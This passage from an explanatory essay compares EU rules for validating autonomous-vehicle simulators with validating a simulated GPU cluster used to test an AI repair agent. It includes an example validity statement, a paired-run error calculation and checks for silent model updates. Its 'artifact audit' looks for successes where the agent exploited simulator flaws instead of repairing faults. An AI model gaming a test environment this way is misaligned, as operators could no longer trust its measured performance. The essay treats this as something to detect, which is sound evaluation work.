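One way around the problem is to test the parts separately. The EU regulation allows manufacturers to validate the vehicle, sensor and environment models individually. Engineers can measure emergency braking on an empty track and, separately, how far away the sensors detect a child-sized dummy. The simulator can then combine the two to simulate an event nobody has staged. This works well if the parts barely affect each other. But hard braking tips a car's nose down, which changes what the camera sees, so the combination can be wrong even if both parts are accurate. Interactions are probably a greater problem on clusters, where thousands of GPUs retrying at once can overload storage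 that works well for each GPU alone.

A manufacturer can also state where the simulator's validity ends. Under the EU regulation, the credibility assessment has to define the limits within which the manufacturer may use the tool, and the new UN rules require documented scope and limitations. By stating these limits, the manufacturer admits that the simulator isn't valid everywhere. Outside them, the manufacturer needs other evidence or must keep the car out of those conditions.

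Monitoring after release can reveal errors that earlier tests missed. In the EU, manufacturers must report serious collisions without delay and certain other problems, such as driving outside the permitted conditions, within a month. They must also show in a yearly report that the cars' safety on the road is consistent with the assessment made before they went on sale. However, someone may be hurt before an error is found, and a very rare error may go unnoticed for years.

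Monitoring should work better for clusters, because they fail more often and a wrong repair usually costs money but kills no one. An operator can compare the agent's simulated and real success rates every month, but this will reveal little about rare faults such as cooling failures.

Testers can also check whether accuracy declines as conditions move away from those used to fit the simulator. They might fit it to jobs on 4 and 8 servers, then record its predictions for 16 and 32 before running those jobs. If the error grows with each step, they have a reason to limit the simulator's stated range to well below 1,000 servers. If it doesn't, they have some support for extending the range a little past 32, but a sudden threshold like the storage bottleneck could still lie just beyond the largest test.

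These replies reduce the risk of trusting a simulator too far, but they don't validate untested predictions. For conditions that no one can test, simulation is most useful for finding failures. Engineers can investigate a simulated crash, but a simulated success far outside the validated range is weak evidence of safety.

### A one-page statement for a simulated cluster

The same approach can produce a short validity statement for a simulated cluster. The example below is invented, and operators would substitute their own numbers and limits.

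| Heading | Statement |
|---|---|
| Claim | For versions of agent A that differ only in their instructions, the repair rate in simulator version 3.2 is on average within 10 points of the rate on our real 64-GPU test cluster. We use the simulator to choose which versions to test on that cluster. |
| Population of incidents | Single faults in one training job on at most 64 GPUs: 40% crashed programs, 35% broken network links and 25% slow GPUs, as in last year's incident records. |
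| Known differences | Simulated jobs restart in 20 seconds, real ones in several minutes. Simulated telemetry has no gaps. No other jobs share the simulated network. We injected every fault, on the real cluster too. |
| Artifact audit | Doing nothing solved none of 200 incidents. Known repairs solved all 200 after we corrected two. New server names made no clear difference. We found no exploit in 30 randomly chosen successes, so up to about 10% of successes could still involve one. |
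| Paired runs | Four versions of agent A attempted 50 different incidents each, once in simulation and once on the real cluster. They repaired 148 of 200 in simulation and 140 in reality. Of these, 20 succeeded only in simulation and 12 only in reality. |
| Uncertainty | The average level gap is 4 points, with a 95% interval of −1.5 to 9.5. We set the 10-point limit before the first run. For slow GPUs alone, the gap is 10 points, with an interval of −4 to 24. |
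| Uses not supported | Comparing agent A with agents that use other language models; predicting success on one type of fault; judging harm to other jobs; silent numerical errors, compound faults or larger jobs; approving unsupervised use. |
| Changes that require a new check | New GPUs, network hardware, drivers, scheduler or monitoring software; a new language model, new tools or new permissions for the agent; a clear shift in the mix of incidents. |

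To be useful, the claim has to extend slightly beyond the four tested versions, since the operator already knows how those performed on the real cluster. The four versions had different instructions and similar level gaps (2, 4, 4 and 6 points), so it is reasonable to extend the claim to a fifth version with new instructions. However, four versions are few, and the 95% interval accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of incidents. The data don't support extending the claim to a different language model.

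The interval comes from the incidents on which the two systems disagreed. If a is the share solved only in simulation and b the share solved only in reality, then:

level gap = a − b

standard error = √[(a + b − (a − b)²) / n]

Here a is 0.10, b is 0.06 and n is 200, so the standard error is 2.8 points.

Because the faults are injected in both the simulator and the real cluster, the pairs test whether the simulated hardware and software respond like the real ones, but not whether the faults resemble those that occur naturally. To support a broader claim, an operator can add a separate set of pairs from natural incidents during supervised use.

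Some changes require repeating only part of the assessment. The EU regulation lets manufacturers carry results over from earlier assessments, and a cluster tester can do the same for the parts that a change doesn't affect. After installing a new type of GPU, the tester would repeat the audit and paired runs for GPU faults but could probably keep the results for broken network links. A new job scheduler could alter every restart, so the tester would need to rerun the known repairs first. A new language model requires new paired runs for every fault type, because the agent may now investigate in ways that the simulator handles badly.

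The provider of a hosted language model may update it under the same name without the operator's knowledge. To catch this, the operator can keep 20 recorded incidents that no developer uses for tuning and run the agent on them every week. Twenty incidents will reveal only a large change in accuracy, but a sudden change in which tools the agent uses or how many readings it requests may show up sooner.
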